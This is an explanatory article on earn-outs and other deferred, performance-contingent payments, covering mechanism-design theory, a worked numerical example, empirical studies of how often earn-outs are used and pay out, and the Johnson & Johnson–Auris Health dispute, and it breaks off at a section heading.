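# Deferred and Performance-Contingent Payments in Mechanism Design

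## Why pay later, and only if things go well

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules for decisions and payments among people who know different things and have different aims. Some of these rules delay part of a payment and set its size once results are known. The buyer of a company may promise its former owners more money if sales reach a target within three years, an arrangement called an earn-out. Boards pay chief executives in shares they can keep only if the company reaches certain targets. Governments lease oil fields in return for a royalty on the oil the winning bidder later pumps.

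When such a deal begins, one side knows something the other does not, or will do something the other cannot observe. A company's owner knows which customers are unhappy, while a buyer may not. A board sees an executive's results but little of the effort behind them. Some of this becomes known over time, and a deferred payment can depend on what the parties have learned by then.

### Knowing, doing and telling the truth

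According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, Leonid Hurwicz described a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which people send messages and a rule written in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Auctions, taxes and bonus schemes all fit this description. A person's type is whatever that person privately knows that matters to the deal, such as the true quality of a firm for sale.

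*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's prize lecture (2007), distinguishes two problems. People may misreport their private information, which is called hidden information or adverse selection. They may also shirk or take resources for themselves when others cannot observe their actions, which is called hidden action or moral hazard. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each person does best by reporting truthfully and acting as intended, given that the others do the same.

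Even a simple trade can give both sides a reason to lie. In one of Myerson's examples, a seller values an object at either 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100, with every combination equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between. A seller who values the object at 0 and admits it will sell for 10 or 50, making 30 on average. By claiming 80, the same seller trades only with a buyer who values the object at 100, but at a price of 90, making 45 on average. The buyer has a matching reason to understate. Myerson's solution changes what happens when the seller reports 0 or the buyer reports 100, but not both. The mediator then sets the price at the other side's reported value and cancels one in six of those trades at random. Neither side can then gain by lying, but one time in twelve they miss a trade that would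 have benefited both.

Cleverer rules cannot improve on this. The revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, holds that any outcome people reach by lying strategically under one set of rules can also be reached under rules where honesty is each person's best strategy. The mediator asks each person for the truth, works out the lie they would have told under the old rules, and applies those rules to that lie. To learn which outcomes are possible, it is therefore enough to consider truthful mechanisms.

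Myerson illustrates hidden action with a project that needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Under a diligent manager it succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position gains a private benefit of 30 and cuts the chance of success to a quarter. The investors cannot see how the manager behaves, but they can see whether the project succeeds, so they promise the manager an amount *w* for success and nothing for failure. The manager does at least as well by being diligent if 0.5*w* ≥ 30 + 0.25*w*, that is, if *w* is at least 120. The manager then expects to receive at least 60, but the project earns only 20 on average beyond its capital, so the investors expect to lose at least 40 and will not fund it.

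That 60 is a rent, meaning pay beyond the minimum needed to get the manager to take part. It exists because of limited liability, the rule that a person cannot lose more than the deal gives them. If the manager had 60 of personal savings to forfeit on failure, a net reward of only 60 for success would be enough, and the investors would keep the whole 20.

### Taking part, on average and every time

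A mechanism also has to attract people. It satisfies individual rationality, or the participation constraint, when everyone expects to do at least as well by taking part as they would with their outside option, which is what they get by refusing. This requirement conflicts with the need for strong incentives. In *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization*, Ma, Meir and colleagues (2018) studied penalties for people who book something scarce and then don't use it, such as a 15-dollar charge for missing a company visit. They point out that a penalty that is too small doesn't change anyone's behaviour, while one that is too large stops people from signing up.

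In symbols, take the owner of a firm who may sell it. Let θ be the owner's type and c(θ) the firm's worth to an owner of that type who keeps it. The owner reports a type r, true or false. The sale then goes ahead with chance q(r), and the buyer pays t(r, s), where s is a result that everyone observes later, such as next year's profit. Let T(r, θ) be the average of t(r, s) over the possible results, each weighted by its chance for a firm of type θ. The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for every type θ and every false report r,

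q(θ) × [T(θ, θ) − c(θ)] ≥ q(r) × [T(r, θ) − c(θ)],

and individually rational if, for every type θ,

q(θ) × [T(θ, θ) − c(θ)] ≥ 0.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes the same pair of conditions for a seller and a buyer, with a price that depends only on their reports. T(r, θ) then does not vary with θ, so a given report brings the same payment whoever makes it. Once the payment also depends on s, the same promise can be worth more to the owner of a good firm than to the owner of a bad one. This difference is why contingent payments help with hidden information.

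Because T is an average, an owner can sensibly accept and still end up worse off than by refusing. Theorists call this condition on T interim individual rationality, because the owner knows θ but not yet s when deciding. The stricter version, ex post individual rationality, requires t(θ, s) ≥ c(θ) for every result s, so that no owner who sells ends up worse off than by refusing.

Whether an agent can lose money can determine which research a payer can buy efficiently. *Buying Opinions* (2022) models someone who pays an agent to gather information. If the agent cares only about average pay and can lose money in some outcomes, the payer can efficiently buy any feasible research that stops short of certainty. If limited liability protects the agent after every outcome, some of that research cannot be bought efficiently under any payment scheme.

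### The date of a payment and what it depends on

A deferred payment comes after the sale, decision or work that it pays for. A contingent payment varies with a later outcome or report. Many contracts combine the two, and people often conflate them, but either can occur alone.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, gives examples of these payments in a manual for its staff. In *Deferred consideration*, a buyer pays £100,000 on completion and a further fixed sum of £200,000 in four yearly instalments of £50,000. In *CG14883*, the buyer pays £200,000 on completion and another £50,000 only if the next year's profits exceed £100,000. In *CG14940*, the buyer of a company's shares pays £100,000 at once and then, for three years, whatever the company earns above £300,000, so nobody can know the total on the day of the sale.

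A payment can be contingent without being deferred. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 3 Business Combinations*, contingent consideration usually means something extra that the buyer owes if stated events occur, but it also includes a buyer's right to recover what it has already paid. In that case the seller has the money from the first day, and how much it keeps depends on results.

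Delay by itself does little about hidden information, because four certain instalments of £50,000 are worth as much to the owner of a bad firm as to the owner of a good one. Delay is useful because it gives the result s time to appear. *Earnouts in M&A* (Charles River Associates, 2026) makes this point about earn-outs, describing them as a way to share risk by tying the price to uncertain performance, and not just as late payment of the purchase price.

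A fixed debt can act somewhat like a contingent payment when the debtor might fail. Jansen (2020), in *Resolving Information Asymmetry Through Contractual Risk Sharing*, found that both earn-outs and seller financing become more common in sales of private firms as the buyer's informational disadvantage grows. In seller financing, the seller lends the buyer part of the price, and the amount of the loan is fixed. But the buyer may have to repay it from the firm's earnings, so an owner who knows the firm is in bad shape has good reason to insist on cash.

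### One contract for a good firm and a bad one

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be good or bad, and only its owner knows which. A good firm is worth 100 to the buyer and 80 to its owner, and a bad firm is worth 40 to the buyer and 30 to its owner. A sale therefore always creates value, 20 if the firm is good and 10 if it is bad, or 15 on average.

No single price leads to both sales. A price of 80 or more attracts both owners, but the buyer then pays at least 80 for a firm worth 70 on average. Below 80, the owner of a good firm refuses to sell, and a buyer who understands this will pay no more than 40 for a firm that is still for sale. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described the same unravelling among used cars. In its numerical model, buyers value every car at 1.5 times what its owner does. But the cars offered at any price *p* are worth on average only *p*/2 to their owners,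 and therefore 3*p*/4 to buyers, so no car is sold.

Cancelling trades at random, as Myerson's mediator does, helps only a little here. Suppose the buyer offers 80 to an owner who reports a good firm, but completes that sale only with probability *q*. The owner of a bad firm could expect 30 + 50*q* from making the same report, so the buyer must pay that much for a firm reported as bad. The buyer's average gain is then ½ × 20*q* + ½ × (10 − 50*q*), or 5 − 15*q*, which is negative when *q* exceeds one third. By the revelation principle, no contract that settles everything at closing can do better without outside money, so at least two in three good firms stay unsold.

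Now let part of the payment wait. Buyer and owner agree on a target that a good firm hits with chance 0.9 and a bad firm with chance 0.2. The buyer pays *a* at closing and *b* later if the firm hits the target. The cheapest pair that both owners will accept solves

*a* + 0.9*b* = 80 (good firm)

*a* + 0.2*b* = 30 (bad firm).

Subtracting one line from the other gives 0.7*b* = 50, so *b* is 71.43 and *a* is 15.71. The owner of a good firm expects 15.71 + 64.29 = 80 and the owner of a bad firm expects 15.71 + 14.29 = 30. Both are just willing to sell, and a slightly larger closing payment would make them prefer to. The buyer gains 20 on a good firm and 10 on a bad one, or 15 on average, which is the entire gain from trade. Neither owner has to report anything, since both get the same contract.

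Choi (2017), in *Facilitating Mergers and Acquisitions with Earnouts and Purchase Price Adjustments*, reaches a similar result for company sales in general. Payments that depend on verifiable later information act as an imperfect check on quality, like a product warranty, and all sellers may end up signing the same contract. Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, shows when a later public signal lets the buyer do as well as if it knew a risk-neutral seller's hidden costs. One sufficient condition is that the signal has at least as many dimensions as the hidden information. The example has two possible results, hit or miss, and two types of firm, so two payments are enough to solve the two equations.

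The averages cover wide swings.

| Firm | Target | Chance | Owner receives | Owner's gain over keeping the firm | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | hit | 0.9 | 87.14 | 7.14 | 12.86 |
| Good | missed | 0.1 | 15.71 | −64.29 | 84.29 |
| Bad | hit | 0.2 | 87.14 | 57.14 | −47.14 |
| Bad | missed | 0.8 | 15.71 | −14.29 | 24.29 |

One time in ten, the owner of a good firm receives only 15.71 for it, and the buyer loses heavily when a bad firm happens to perform well. The contract is individually rational in expectation but not ex post. Changing its terms cannot fix this, because the owner of a good firm is safe after every result only if the payment is always at least 80. The owner of a bad firm could sign the same contract and also collect at least 80, which leaves the buyer in the same position as under the single price.

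Limited liability constrains the buyer when the two firms' chances of hitting the target are closer together. Without this constraint, the later payment would be 50 divided by the difference between those chances. With chances of 0.6 and 0.5, the buyer would have to promise 500 for a hit, and the owner would have to pay the buyer 220 at closing, which few owners could afford. If the closing payment cannot fall below zero, the buyer's best contract in such cases pays only for a hit. With chances of 0.9 and 0.45, it pays 88.89 for a hit and nothing at closing. The owner of a good firm still expects 80, but the owner of a bad firm now expects 40, a rent of 10, and the buyer's average gain drops from 15 to 10. If the bad firm's chance rises above 0.675, the buyer loses money on average. *Optimal Contracting in Agency with Verifiable Ex Post Information*, by Kessler, Lülfesmann and Schmitz, analyses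 this kind of problem, in which an informative but imperfect signal of a hidden type becomes public and limited liability rules out very large penalties.

Theorists have long been suspicious of the result that a buyer can take the whole gain. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that this is possible in a wide class of models, which would make private information worthless to the people who hold it. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) lists reasons why full extraction may fail, among them risk aversion, limited liability, budget constraints, collusion and competition, and proves that it also fails when uncertainty is large enough. The example is fragile in this way because the buyer has to know the figures 0.9 and 0.2. If the owner of a good firm puts its chance of success at 0.85, the contract is worth 76.43 to the owner, who keeps the firm.

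### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic rests on five further assumptions, which the cases relax one at a time. The first is that the target is verifiable, meaning that both sides, and a court if necessary, can establish whether the firm hit it. A sales figure may be verifiable, but the potential of a laboratory's research usually is not.

The example also assumes that nobody can tamper with the result. Suppose the former owner still runs the firm and can raise a bad firm's chance of hitting the target from 0.2 to 0.5 by pulling next year's sales forward. The owner then expects to receive 51.43 for a firm worth 40 to the buyer. If the buyer runs the firm, the buyer has a reason to miss the target, because doing so saves 71.43. Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, ended in court over the buyer's conduct after closing. Choi shows that the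 parties may forgo an earn-out when tampering is a serious concern.

This assumes that the buyer will pay when the time comes. If the owners believe there is a one-in-five chance that the buyer will go bankrupt or refuse to pay, the contract is worth 67.14 to the owner of a good firm and 27.14 to the owner of a bad one, and both turn it down.

The example assumes that nobody minds waiting for payment. An owner who values money next year at 90% of money today would value the good firm's contract at only 73.57. The buyer can make up for the delay by raising the later payment to 79.37, which costs nothing extra in present value if the buyer discounts the future at the same rate. If the owner is more impatient than the buyer, delaying payment raises the buyer's cost, and how much to delay is a central question when the pay is for hidden effort.

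The example assumes that nobody minds risk. But a family with most of its wealth in a good firm would care about a one-in-ten chance of receiving only 15.71. It would want more than 80 in expectation, and the premium would reduce the buyer's gain of 20 by the same amount.

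## Earn-outs in company acquisitions: why they are used and how often they pay

The contract that got both the good firm and the bad one sold is the simplest kind of earn-out. Most real ones are more complicated. In *Information Challenges and the Use of Earnouts in Mergers and Acquisitions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Choi gives the example of a buyer who pays $10 million at closing, plus three times any earnings above $1 million over the following year. Earnings here means EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If the firm earns $1.6 million, its former owners receive another $1.8 million. If it earns $800,000, they receive nothing more.

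### What a typical earn-out promises

An earn-out usually makes up about a third of the price. Quinn (2013), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, examined 56 earn-outs that listed American companies agreed to in 2009. On average, they made up 34.6% of the maximum price. Among drug companies the share was 68.5%, since much of a drug company's value can depend on whether a regulator approves one product. Bates, Neyland and Wang (2016), in *Financing Acquisitions with Earnouts*, found an average of 33% across 1,823 earn-outs from 1988 to 2014.

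Most earn-outs run for one to five years. Those Quinn studied averaged 2.2 years, and 39% lasted only one. ABF Journal (2025) reported that none of the 2024 earn-outs in data from SRS Acquiom, which represents selling shareholders after a sale, ran longer than four years. A longer period gives the firm's quality more time to show, but also exposes the seller to more events unrelated to quality.

In Quinn's sample, 54% of earn-outs depended on revenue and 14% on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration or another regulator. Most of the rest used profit or a mixture of measures. Revenue is easier to agree on than profit. The law firm Goulston & Storrs (2024) points out that with a profit target the buyer and seller must also settle which expenses count, including how much of the buyer's overheads the acquired business should bear.

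All-or-nothing contracts are simple to run, but a seller who can see that the firm will miss the target has no reason to keep trying. Splitting the payment into steps reduces this problem. When Sanofi bought the biotechnology company Genzyme in 2011, it paid $74 a share in cash and promised up to $14 more. One dollar depended on production of two existing drugs and another on approval of a new one, Lemtrada. The other $12 would fall due in four steps as sales passed $400 million, $1.8 billion, $2.3 billion and $2.8 billion. A sliding scale like Choi's has no steps and works much like the royalties in auctions paid in shares of future revenue. The $14 also caps what the buyer can owe, and researchers usually measure what an earn-out is worth, or what it pays, as a share of that maximum.

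Whoever runs the firm during the earn-out period can manipulate the result that determines the payment. Goulston & Storrs describe arrangements that go as far as leaving the seller in full control. *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes how each side may come to accuse the other of manipulation.

### Four reasons to make part of the price wait

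The seller may simply know more, as the owner did in the example of the good firm and the bad one.

An earn-out can also help when the two sides know the same facts but honestly disagree about what they imply. Suppose a firm will be worth 100 if it wins a large contract and 50 if it doesn't. The seller puts the chance of winning at 80% and so values the firm at 90. The buyer puts it at 40% and values the firm at 70. No fixed price suits both. Suppose instead that the buyer pays 50 at closing and another 50 if the firm wins the contract. The seller expects the second payment to be worth 40, while the buyer expects it to cost 20. The seller therefore expects to receive 90 in all and the buyer expects to pay 70, so both consider the price fair even though they still disagree about the chance of winning.

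Cadman, Carrizosa and Faurel (2013), in *Economic Determinants and Information Environment Effects of Earnouts*, state the general condition for a deal. The seller accepts if the closing payment plus the expected earn-out, using the seller's estimate of the probability that it will be paid, is at least the seller's valuation of the firm. The buyer accepts if the same sum, using the buyer's estimate, is no more than the buyer's valuation. An all-or-nothing earn-out can therefore bridge a valuation gap no larger than its size times the difference between the two probabilities, which in the example is 50 × 0.4 = 20.

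This makes earn-outs less effective at bridging valuation gaps than a common illustration implies. In Choi's version, the buyer says a firm is worth $10 million, the seller says $15 million, and they agree on $10 million at closing and up to $5 million later. Those terms match both valuations only if the seller is certain the $5 million will be paid and the buyer is certain it won't. If the seller puts the chance of payment at 80% and the buyer puts it at 40%, bridging the gap takes an earn-out of $12.5 million, with $5 million paid at closing. In practice a smaller earn-out may be enough, because sellers often accept less than they argue for.

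The seller's value of 40 for the later payment and the buyer's value of 20 cannot both be right. If the true chance of payment is 60%, the payment is worth 30, and each side has misjudged it by 10. Their disagreement can get a deal signed, but any real gain has to come from the firm being worth more under the buyer's ownership. The contract works only because the buyer keeps its estimate of 40% after hearing the seller's estimate of 80%. A buyer who thought the seller was better informed would raise its estimate, and the problem would again be one of hidden information.

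A third possible reason for an earn-out is that the buyer wants the founders to stay. Contracts seldom make this explicit. American accounting rules treat a payment that requires someone to remain employed as wages, and only 5% of the deals in Quinn's sample disclosed one. Cadman and colleagues assume that managers will stay even without such a requirement if the firm is likely to hit its target with them and much less likely to do so without them. A buyer who mainly wants to keep people should therefore set a target that is easy to reach, while one who wants them to work harder should set a target the firm could easily hit or miss, because extra effort is then most likely to change the result.

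The buyer may also be short of cash. An earn-out lets it hold back a third of the price for a year or two, which in effect makes the seller a lender. The benefit here comes almost entirely from the delay rather than the performance condition, so an ordinary loan from the seller would work as well.

| Explanation | Deals that should have earn-outs | What else should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows more | Private firms, research-heavy firms, buyers from another industry | The buyer expects to pay well below the maximum, and revises that estimate a lot |
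| The two sides disagree | Firms whose prospects are uncertain, which are often the same firms | The same |
| The buyer wants the founders to stay | Firms whose managers are hard to replace | The buyer expects to pay close to the maximum, and the managers stay |
| The buyer lacks cash | Buyers who cannot borrow cheaply, sellers with money to spare | The buyer expects to pay close to the maximum, and the seller gets a higher price for waiting |

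The first two rows are nearly identical, and this has dogged the research.

### Which deals have them

*Earnouts in Mergers* (Kohers and Ang, 2000) studied 938 completed acquisitions with earn-outs from 1984 to 1996. It concluded that the contracts protect buyers against overpaying for firms that are hard to value and act as bonuses for managers who stay. The buyers' share prices rose when the deals were announced and did not fall back over the next three years. Sellers often received earn-out payments, and a high percentage of managers stayed beyond the end of the earn-out. This retention is consistent with earn-outs working as a bonus, but managers also tend to stay, and earn-outs tend to pay, when a firm is doing well.

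*Earnouts* (Datar, Frankel and Wolfson, 2001) compared acquisitions made with and without earn-outs from 1990 to 1997. About 5% of purchases of private companies included an earn-out, against less than 1% of purchases of public ones. Earn-outs were also more common when the target was small, was in a different industry from the buyer, sold services or had valuable assets that did not appear in its accounts. They were rarer in industries with many acquisitions, where buyers have plenty of recent sales for comparison, and there were very few in buyouts involving the target's own managers.

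That last result is the best evidence in the study for hidden information, since a manager buying the firm already knows what the seller knows. But it doesn't rule out honest disagreement, because people who have run the same firm for years probably see its future similarly. Datar and colleagues also compared earn-outs with payment in the buyer's shares and found that the need for finance mattered more for the choice of shares.

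In *Earnouts*, Cain, Denis and Denis (2011) studied the terms of earn-out contracts in acquisitions from 1994 to 2003. Earn-outs were larger when the target was private or came from an industry with fast growth or volatile share prices. They ran longer when more time would help settle the uncertainty. Cain and colleagues concluded that the parties write the terms to limit the costs of both uncertainty about the target's value and effort that the buyer cannot observe. Quinn objects that they treat uncertainty and hidden information as the same thing. The objection is fair, but their measures could hardly have told the two apart, because a firm that is difficult for a buyer to value, such as a young software firm, is often difficult for its founder to value too.

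Later work has mostly repeated these findings. *Earnouts in mergers and acquisitions* (Dahlen, 2024) reviewed 64 papers, which together tested 71 possible influences on the use of earn-outs. The results for private targets and for the target's industry hold up well. The papers disagree on 14 of the influences.

### What buyers expected to pay

Since 2009, American accounting rules have required a listed company that agrees to an earn-out to publish an estimate of what the earn-out will cost, known as its fair value, and to revise the estimate every quarter. These estimates give researchers better data than lists of deals. OptionsXpress, for example, bought Optionetics in 2009 for $18.4 million plus up to $35 million later. It first estimated the later payment at $14.5 million, cut the estimate to about $12 million after a year and $4.8 million after two, and in the end paid nothing. Each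 cut also raised OptionsXpress's reported profit, so a missed target can improve a buyer's reported results as well as save it money.

Quinn used these estimates to test whether sellers who know their firms are good accept earn-outs to prove it. If so, Quinn reasoned, buyers' estimates should rise after closing as they discover that the sellers were telling the truth. Instead, across the 56 deals, the average estimate, counting any money already paid, fell from 70% of the maximum at closing to 53% two years later. Quinn concluded that earn-outs deal with uncertainty that both sides share and do little to reveal what sellers know.

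The fall is real, but it doesn't support that conclusion. If only the owners of good firms accept earn-outs, a sensible buyer knows this at closing and already has a high estimate. If all owners accept, as in the good-firm and bad-firm example, the buyer first expects a hit 55% of the time, then learns that the chance is 90% for some firms and 20% for others, which still averages 55%. Neither case predicts a rise. Shared uncertainty doesn't predict a fall either, unless the buyers were too hopeful or had bad luck. Quinn notes that the economy was weak at the time, which may explain much of the fall.

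The details seem to support the hidden-information explanation rather more than Quinn allows. Where buyer and seller came from the same industry, the estimate fell from 69% to 62%, a change small enough to be chance. Where they came from different industries, it fell from 71% to 40%, so the buyers who knew least about what they were buying got the most bad news. The sellers may have known some of that news all along, and in those deals the earn-out protected the buyer from overpaying. These conclusions are tentative, though, because there were only 56 deals.

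Cadman and colleagues studied a larger sample and used the buyer's first estimate of the earn-out, as a share of the maximum, as a clue to the buyer's motive. A low ratio should mean that the buyer doubts the seller's forecast, a middle ratio that it wants to encourage effort, and a high ratio that it wants to keep the managers or save cash. The average ratio among 225 earn-outs was 54%. For 162 of these, they could also trace when the target's managers left, up to June 2013.

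| Buyer's first estimate, as share of maximum | Earn-outs | Average time managers stayed | Buyer's yearly operating cash flow, as share of its assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 47 | 2.0 years | 5% |
| Between 25% and 75% | 108 | 2.3 years | 9% |
| 75% or more | 70 | 2.6 years | 8% |

Managers stayed longest where the buyer expected to pay nearly all of the earn-out. At any given time, they were less than half as likely to leave as managers in the group with the lowest expected payments, after adjusting for the performance of the buyer's shares and the target's industry. High payment estimates were also more common in industries where managers are harder to replace. In the lowest group, the estimates changed much more in later quarters, as would be expected if the parties were uncertain at the start.

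This is the best support there is for the retention explanation, but it does not separate retention from effort. Managers in the middle group also stayed longer than those in the lowest, and they did not differ significantly from those in the highest. Cadman and colleagues put both hidden information and honest disagreement in the lowest group and do not try to distinguish them. Their main regression explains only about 3% of the variation in the ratio. Contrary to their prediction, the buyers with the weakest cash flow were in the lowest group rather than the highest.

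### Buyers short of cash

Bates and colleagues, by contrast, find that buyers who have more trouble raising money use earn-outs more often. Their sample is by far the largest of these, with 2,467 earn-outs among 28,097 bids by listed American companies from 1988 to 2014. On one standard index of how hard it is for a buyer to raise money, the half with more difficulty used earn-outs in 12.4% of deals and the rest in 5.9%. Controlling for the kind of firm being bought narrowed the gap, but it stayed at three to five percentage points on most of their measures, against an overall rate of about 9%. Use peaked at almost 17% in 2009, when credit was scarce. Among the 4,270 deals with known funding sources, those with earn-outs were about six percentage points less likely to involve new borrowing or new shares.

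In 2,992 sales of subsidiaries, parent companies with more cash were more likely to agree to an earn-out. If earn-outs only settled disagreements about value, the seller's cash shouldn't matter, so this suggests they also serve as loans from the seller to the buyer. But cash-rich sellers may simply be more willing to bear risk, which would make any kind of earn-out easier for them to accept.

Bates and colleagues also found that deals with earn-outs had higher prices relative to the target's sales, and they interpreted the difference as a reward to sellers for waiting. But they counted every earn-out at its maximum, and sellers often collect much less than that, so some of the apparent reward was never paid.

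Both studies found that buyers who were short of money tended to record low estimates for their earn-outs. Among the 320 earn-outs with published estimates that Bates and colleagues examined, for instance, smaller buyers were about ten percentage points more likely to be in the bottom quarter. Cadman and colleagues took this pattern as evidence against the cash explanation, but Bates and colleagues suggest that these buyers understate what they owe in order to look less indebted. If so, these buyers' estimates are a poor guide to their motives, and Cadman and colleagues' test cannot settle whether the cash explanation is right. Erel (2018), in *Discussion*, a response to the published version of the paper by Bates and colleagues, asks how much any of this matters economically, given how small a part earn-outs play in acquisitions as a whole.

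On balance, a shortage of cash seems to make a buyer more likely to propose an earn-out, but it doesn't explain why the payment is conditional, since a fixed debt would also save cash. Doubt about the firm's value explains the condition. We can't tell from these studies whether that doubt comes from private information or from honest disagreement.

### How common they are

Estimates of how common earn-outs are vary considerably with the source. Academic databases give low figures, such as 3.4% of the 22,000 deals in Quinn's initial sample, partly because they include many large purchases of public companies and partly because they often miss the terms of small private ones. Firms that handle private sales find much higher rates. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports earn-outs in 24% of private-company sales that closed in 2025, excluding life sciences. The rate was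 30% for deals worth $50 million or less and 6% for those above $750 million. In biotechnology and pharmaceuticals it was 78%. The data come from acquisitions for which SRS Acquiom provided services, which Wallen (2026), in *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study*, describes as more than 2,300 deals worth $569 billion that closed between 2020 and 2025.

SRS Acquiom describes earn-outs as on the rise. They appeared in 17% of deals over 2014 to 2022, 33% in 2023, 22% in 2024 and most recently 24%, which Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) calls a small comeback. The American Bar Association, which samples private-company agreements separately, shows a decline. Earn-outs appeared in 38% of agreements in its 2011 study. For 2018–19, they appeared in 27% of 151 agreements worth between $30 million and $750 million, according to Jackson Walker's *Earnouts in M&A Transactions* (2020). The share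 fell from 26% to 18% between its two most recent studies, according to Business Law Today's *Announcing the ABA’s 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study*.

These samples differ in deal size and period, so the trends may not conflict. Business Law Today interprets the fall as a sign that buyers and sellers were closer on price, while SRS Acquiom attributes the rise to persistent gaps. Both treat honest disagreement as the main explanation, which is the usual view among people who negotiate these contracts.

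Dahlen cites the law firm CMS for a European rate of 26% in 2021, up from 19% over 2010 to 2020.

### How much they pay

The best recent data on payouts come from SRS Acquiom, which followed 100 sales of private companies, outside life sciences, that closed between 2021 and mid-2024 and included an earn-out. Sellers received something in 59% of the sales. Across all 100, buyers had so far paid 21% of the maximum. Sellers who received anything typically got about half of the maximum in their contract. The median was 43% where the closing payment was $50 million or less, and 67% in larger deals.

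If 59% of sellers each received half of their earn-out, total payments would be about 30% of the amount promised, not 21%. Either the largest earn-outs paid out the smallest share or some payments were not yet due, and the published figures don't show which.

Earn-outs in life sciences deals pay out about as poorly, although their contracts are very different. SRS Acquiom's data cover nearly 350 such deals since 2008. Buyers had paid something on 22% of the milestones that had come due, and had paid 19% of the total money attached to those milestones.

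At that first rate, the payment of 50 from the disagreement example would bring in 10.5 on average, a quarter of what the seller expected to receive and half of what the sceptical buyer expected to pay. The comparison is rough, because the maximum under a sliding scale may be a figure that neither side thought likely. But buyers, who had less reason than sellers to be hopeful, estimated at closing that they would pay 70% of the maximum in Quinn's study and 54% in the study by Cadman and colleagues.

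Quinn suggests that some sellers treat an earn-out that is unlikely to pay as a lottery ticket on top of a closing payment they already find acceptable. These sellers lose little if the firm misses its target. But a seller who accepted a low closing payment because they were almost certain of receiving the rest may then have sold the firm for less than it was worth to them.

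## Johnson and Johnson's purchase of Auris Health

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J), the American healthcare group, bought Auris Health, a Californian maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. The robots reached none of them, and Auris's former shareholders sued. In January 2026 the shareholders won about $811 million.

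The lawsuit put J&J's emails and forecasts on the public record, so this case shows the buyer's side of an earn-out more clearly than statistical studies can. Fortis Advisors represented Auris's shareholders. *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024) sets out the trial judge's findings after ten days of testimony, and *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) gives the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on appeal.

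### What the two sides agreed

J&J sells surgical instruments and was losing business to Intuitive Surgical, because hospitals that bought Intuitive's da Vinci robot also bought Intuitive's instruments. J&J was developing its own robot, Verb, but it had fallen years behind schedule. Auris had two robots. Monarch, already on sale, sent a thin, flexible scope through the airways to find lung cancer. iPlatform, a six-armed prototype, would compete with both da Vinci and Verb.

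Frederic Moll, who ran Auris and had co-founded Intuitive, wasn't looking for a buyer. Auris could raise money and stay independent, and its managers feared that J&J would favour Verb. Because their outside option was so good, they would accept a deferred payment only if J&J also made a promise about how it would treat the robots.

| Milestone | Payment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance of iPlatform for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | $400 million | End of 2021 |
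| Clearance of iPlatform for complex upper abdominal surgery | $150 million | End of 2023 |
| The same for colorectal and lower abdominal surgery | $150 million | End of 2023 |
| The same for urological surgery | $150 million | End of 2023 |
| The same for gynaecological surgery | $150 million | End of 2023 |
| Clearance of either robot for a type of surgery inside the digestive tract | $150 million | End of 2023 |
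| Clearance of Monarch for urinary tract procedures | $100 million | End of 2020 |
| Clearance of Monarch for destroying diseased soft tissue | $100 million | End of 2022 |
| Total sales of J&J's robots reach $575 million | $500 million | End of 2022 |
| Total sales of J&J's robots reach $1.65 billion | $500 million | End of 2024 |

Each of the eight regulatory milestones required a specific kind of clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a "510(k) premarket notification", for which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of surgical robots usually sought clearance for a simple version first, which they could then use as the comparison device for more capable ones. The iPlatform milestones followed the same order.

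The estimates that J&J and Auris made before signing imply nearly the same expected payment for the six milestones that iPlatform could meet, about $902 million by J&J's estimates and $898 million by Auris's. J&J put the chance of the first iPlatform milestone at 85%, while Auris put it at 65%. For the later iPlatform milestones, J&J's figure was 75%, and the court's blended figure of 80% implies that Auris's was about 85%. The similar totals are surprising because people usually explain earn-outs by saying that the seller is more optimistic than the buyer, and LeGrow also describes this one as a way to bridge a gap in valuation. If the two sides disagreed about what Auris was worth, they disagreed about something else, perhaps future sales.

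Auris, with Intuitive in mind, first asked J&J to promise the efforts that a medical device company of J&J's size would make. J&J offered its own standards instead, saying they were higher than the industry's. The final contract required J&J to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve each regulatory milestone, defined as efforts in line with its usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, competition, the difficulty of getting approval and expected profit.

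J&J also agreed not to act with the intention of avoiding an earn-out payment and not to let the cost of a payment influence its business decisions. These prohibitions applied to all ten milestones, but the effort clause did not cover the two sales milestones, which were worth $1 billion of the $2.35 billion earn-out.

### What J&J concealed

Monarch could meet the soft-tissue milestone only with a J&J catheter called NeuWave FLEX, which the FDA had not approved for use in the lung. J&J was testing that use on ten patients. On 4 December 2018 one of them died, and on 13 December the FDA began an inspection. J&J's deal team heard about this on 14 January 2019. Ten days later Alex Gorsky, J&J's chief executive, told Moll that the milestone was so certain that J&J regarded the $100 million as an "effective up front" payment. Auris learned of the death only after the sale had closed.

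In the example of the good firm and the bad one, only the owner had hidden information. Here the buyer had some too, and its incentive was the opposite of the owner's. A buyer who knows that a target is in doubt would rather pay with a promise tied to that target than with cash. If Moll believed Gorsky, the promise of $100 million would have seemed to him worth nearly that much. The court later valued it at $60.9 million as of that conversation. A seller therefore has reason to be suspicious when a buyer proposes a milestone that depends on the buyer's own product.

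### What J&J did after closing

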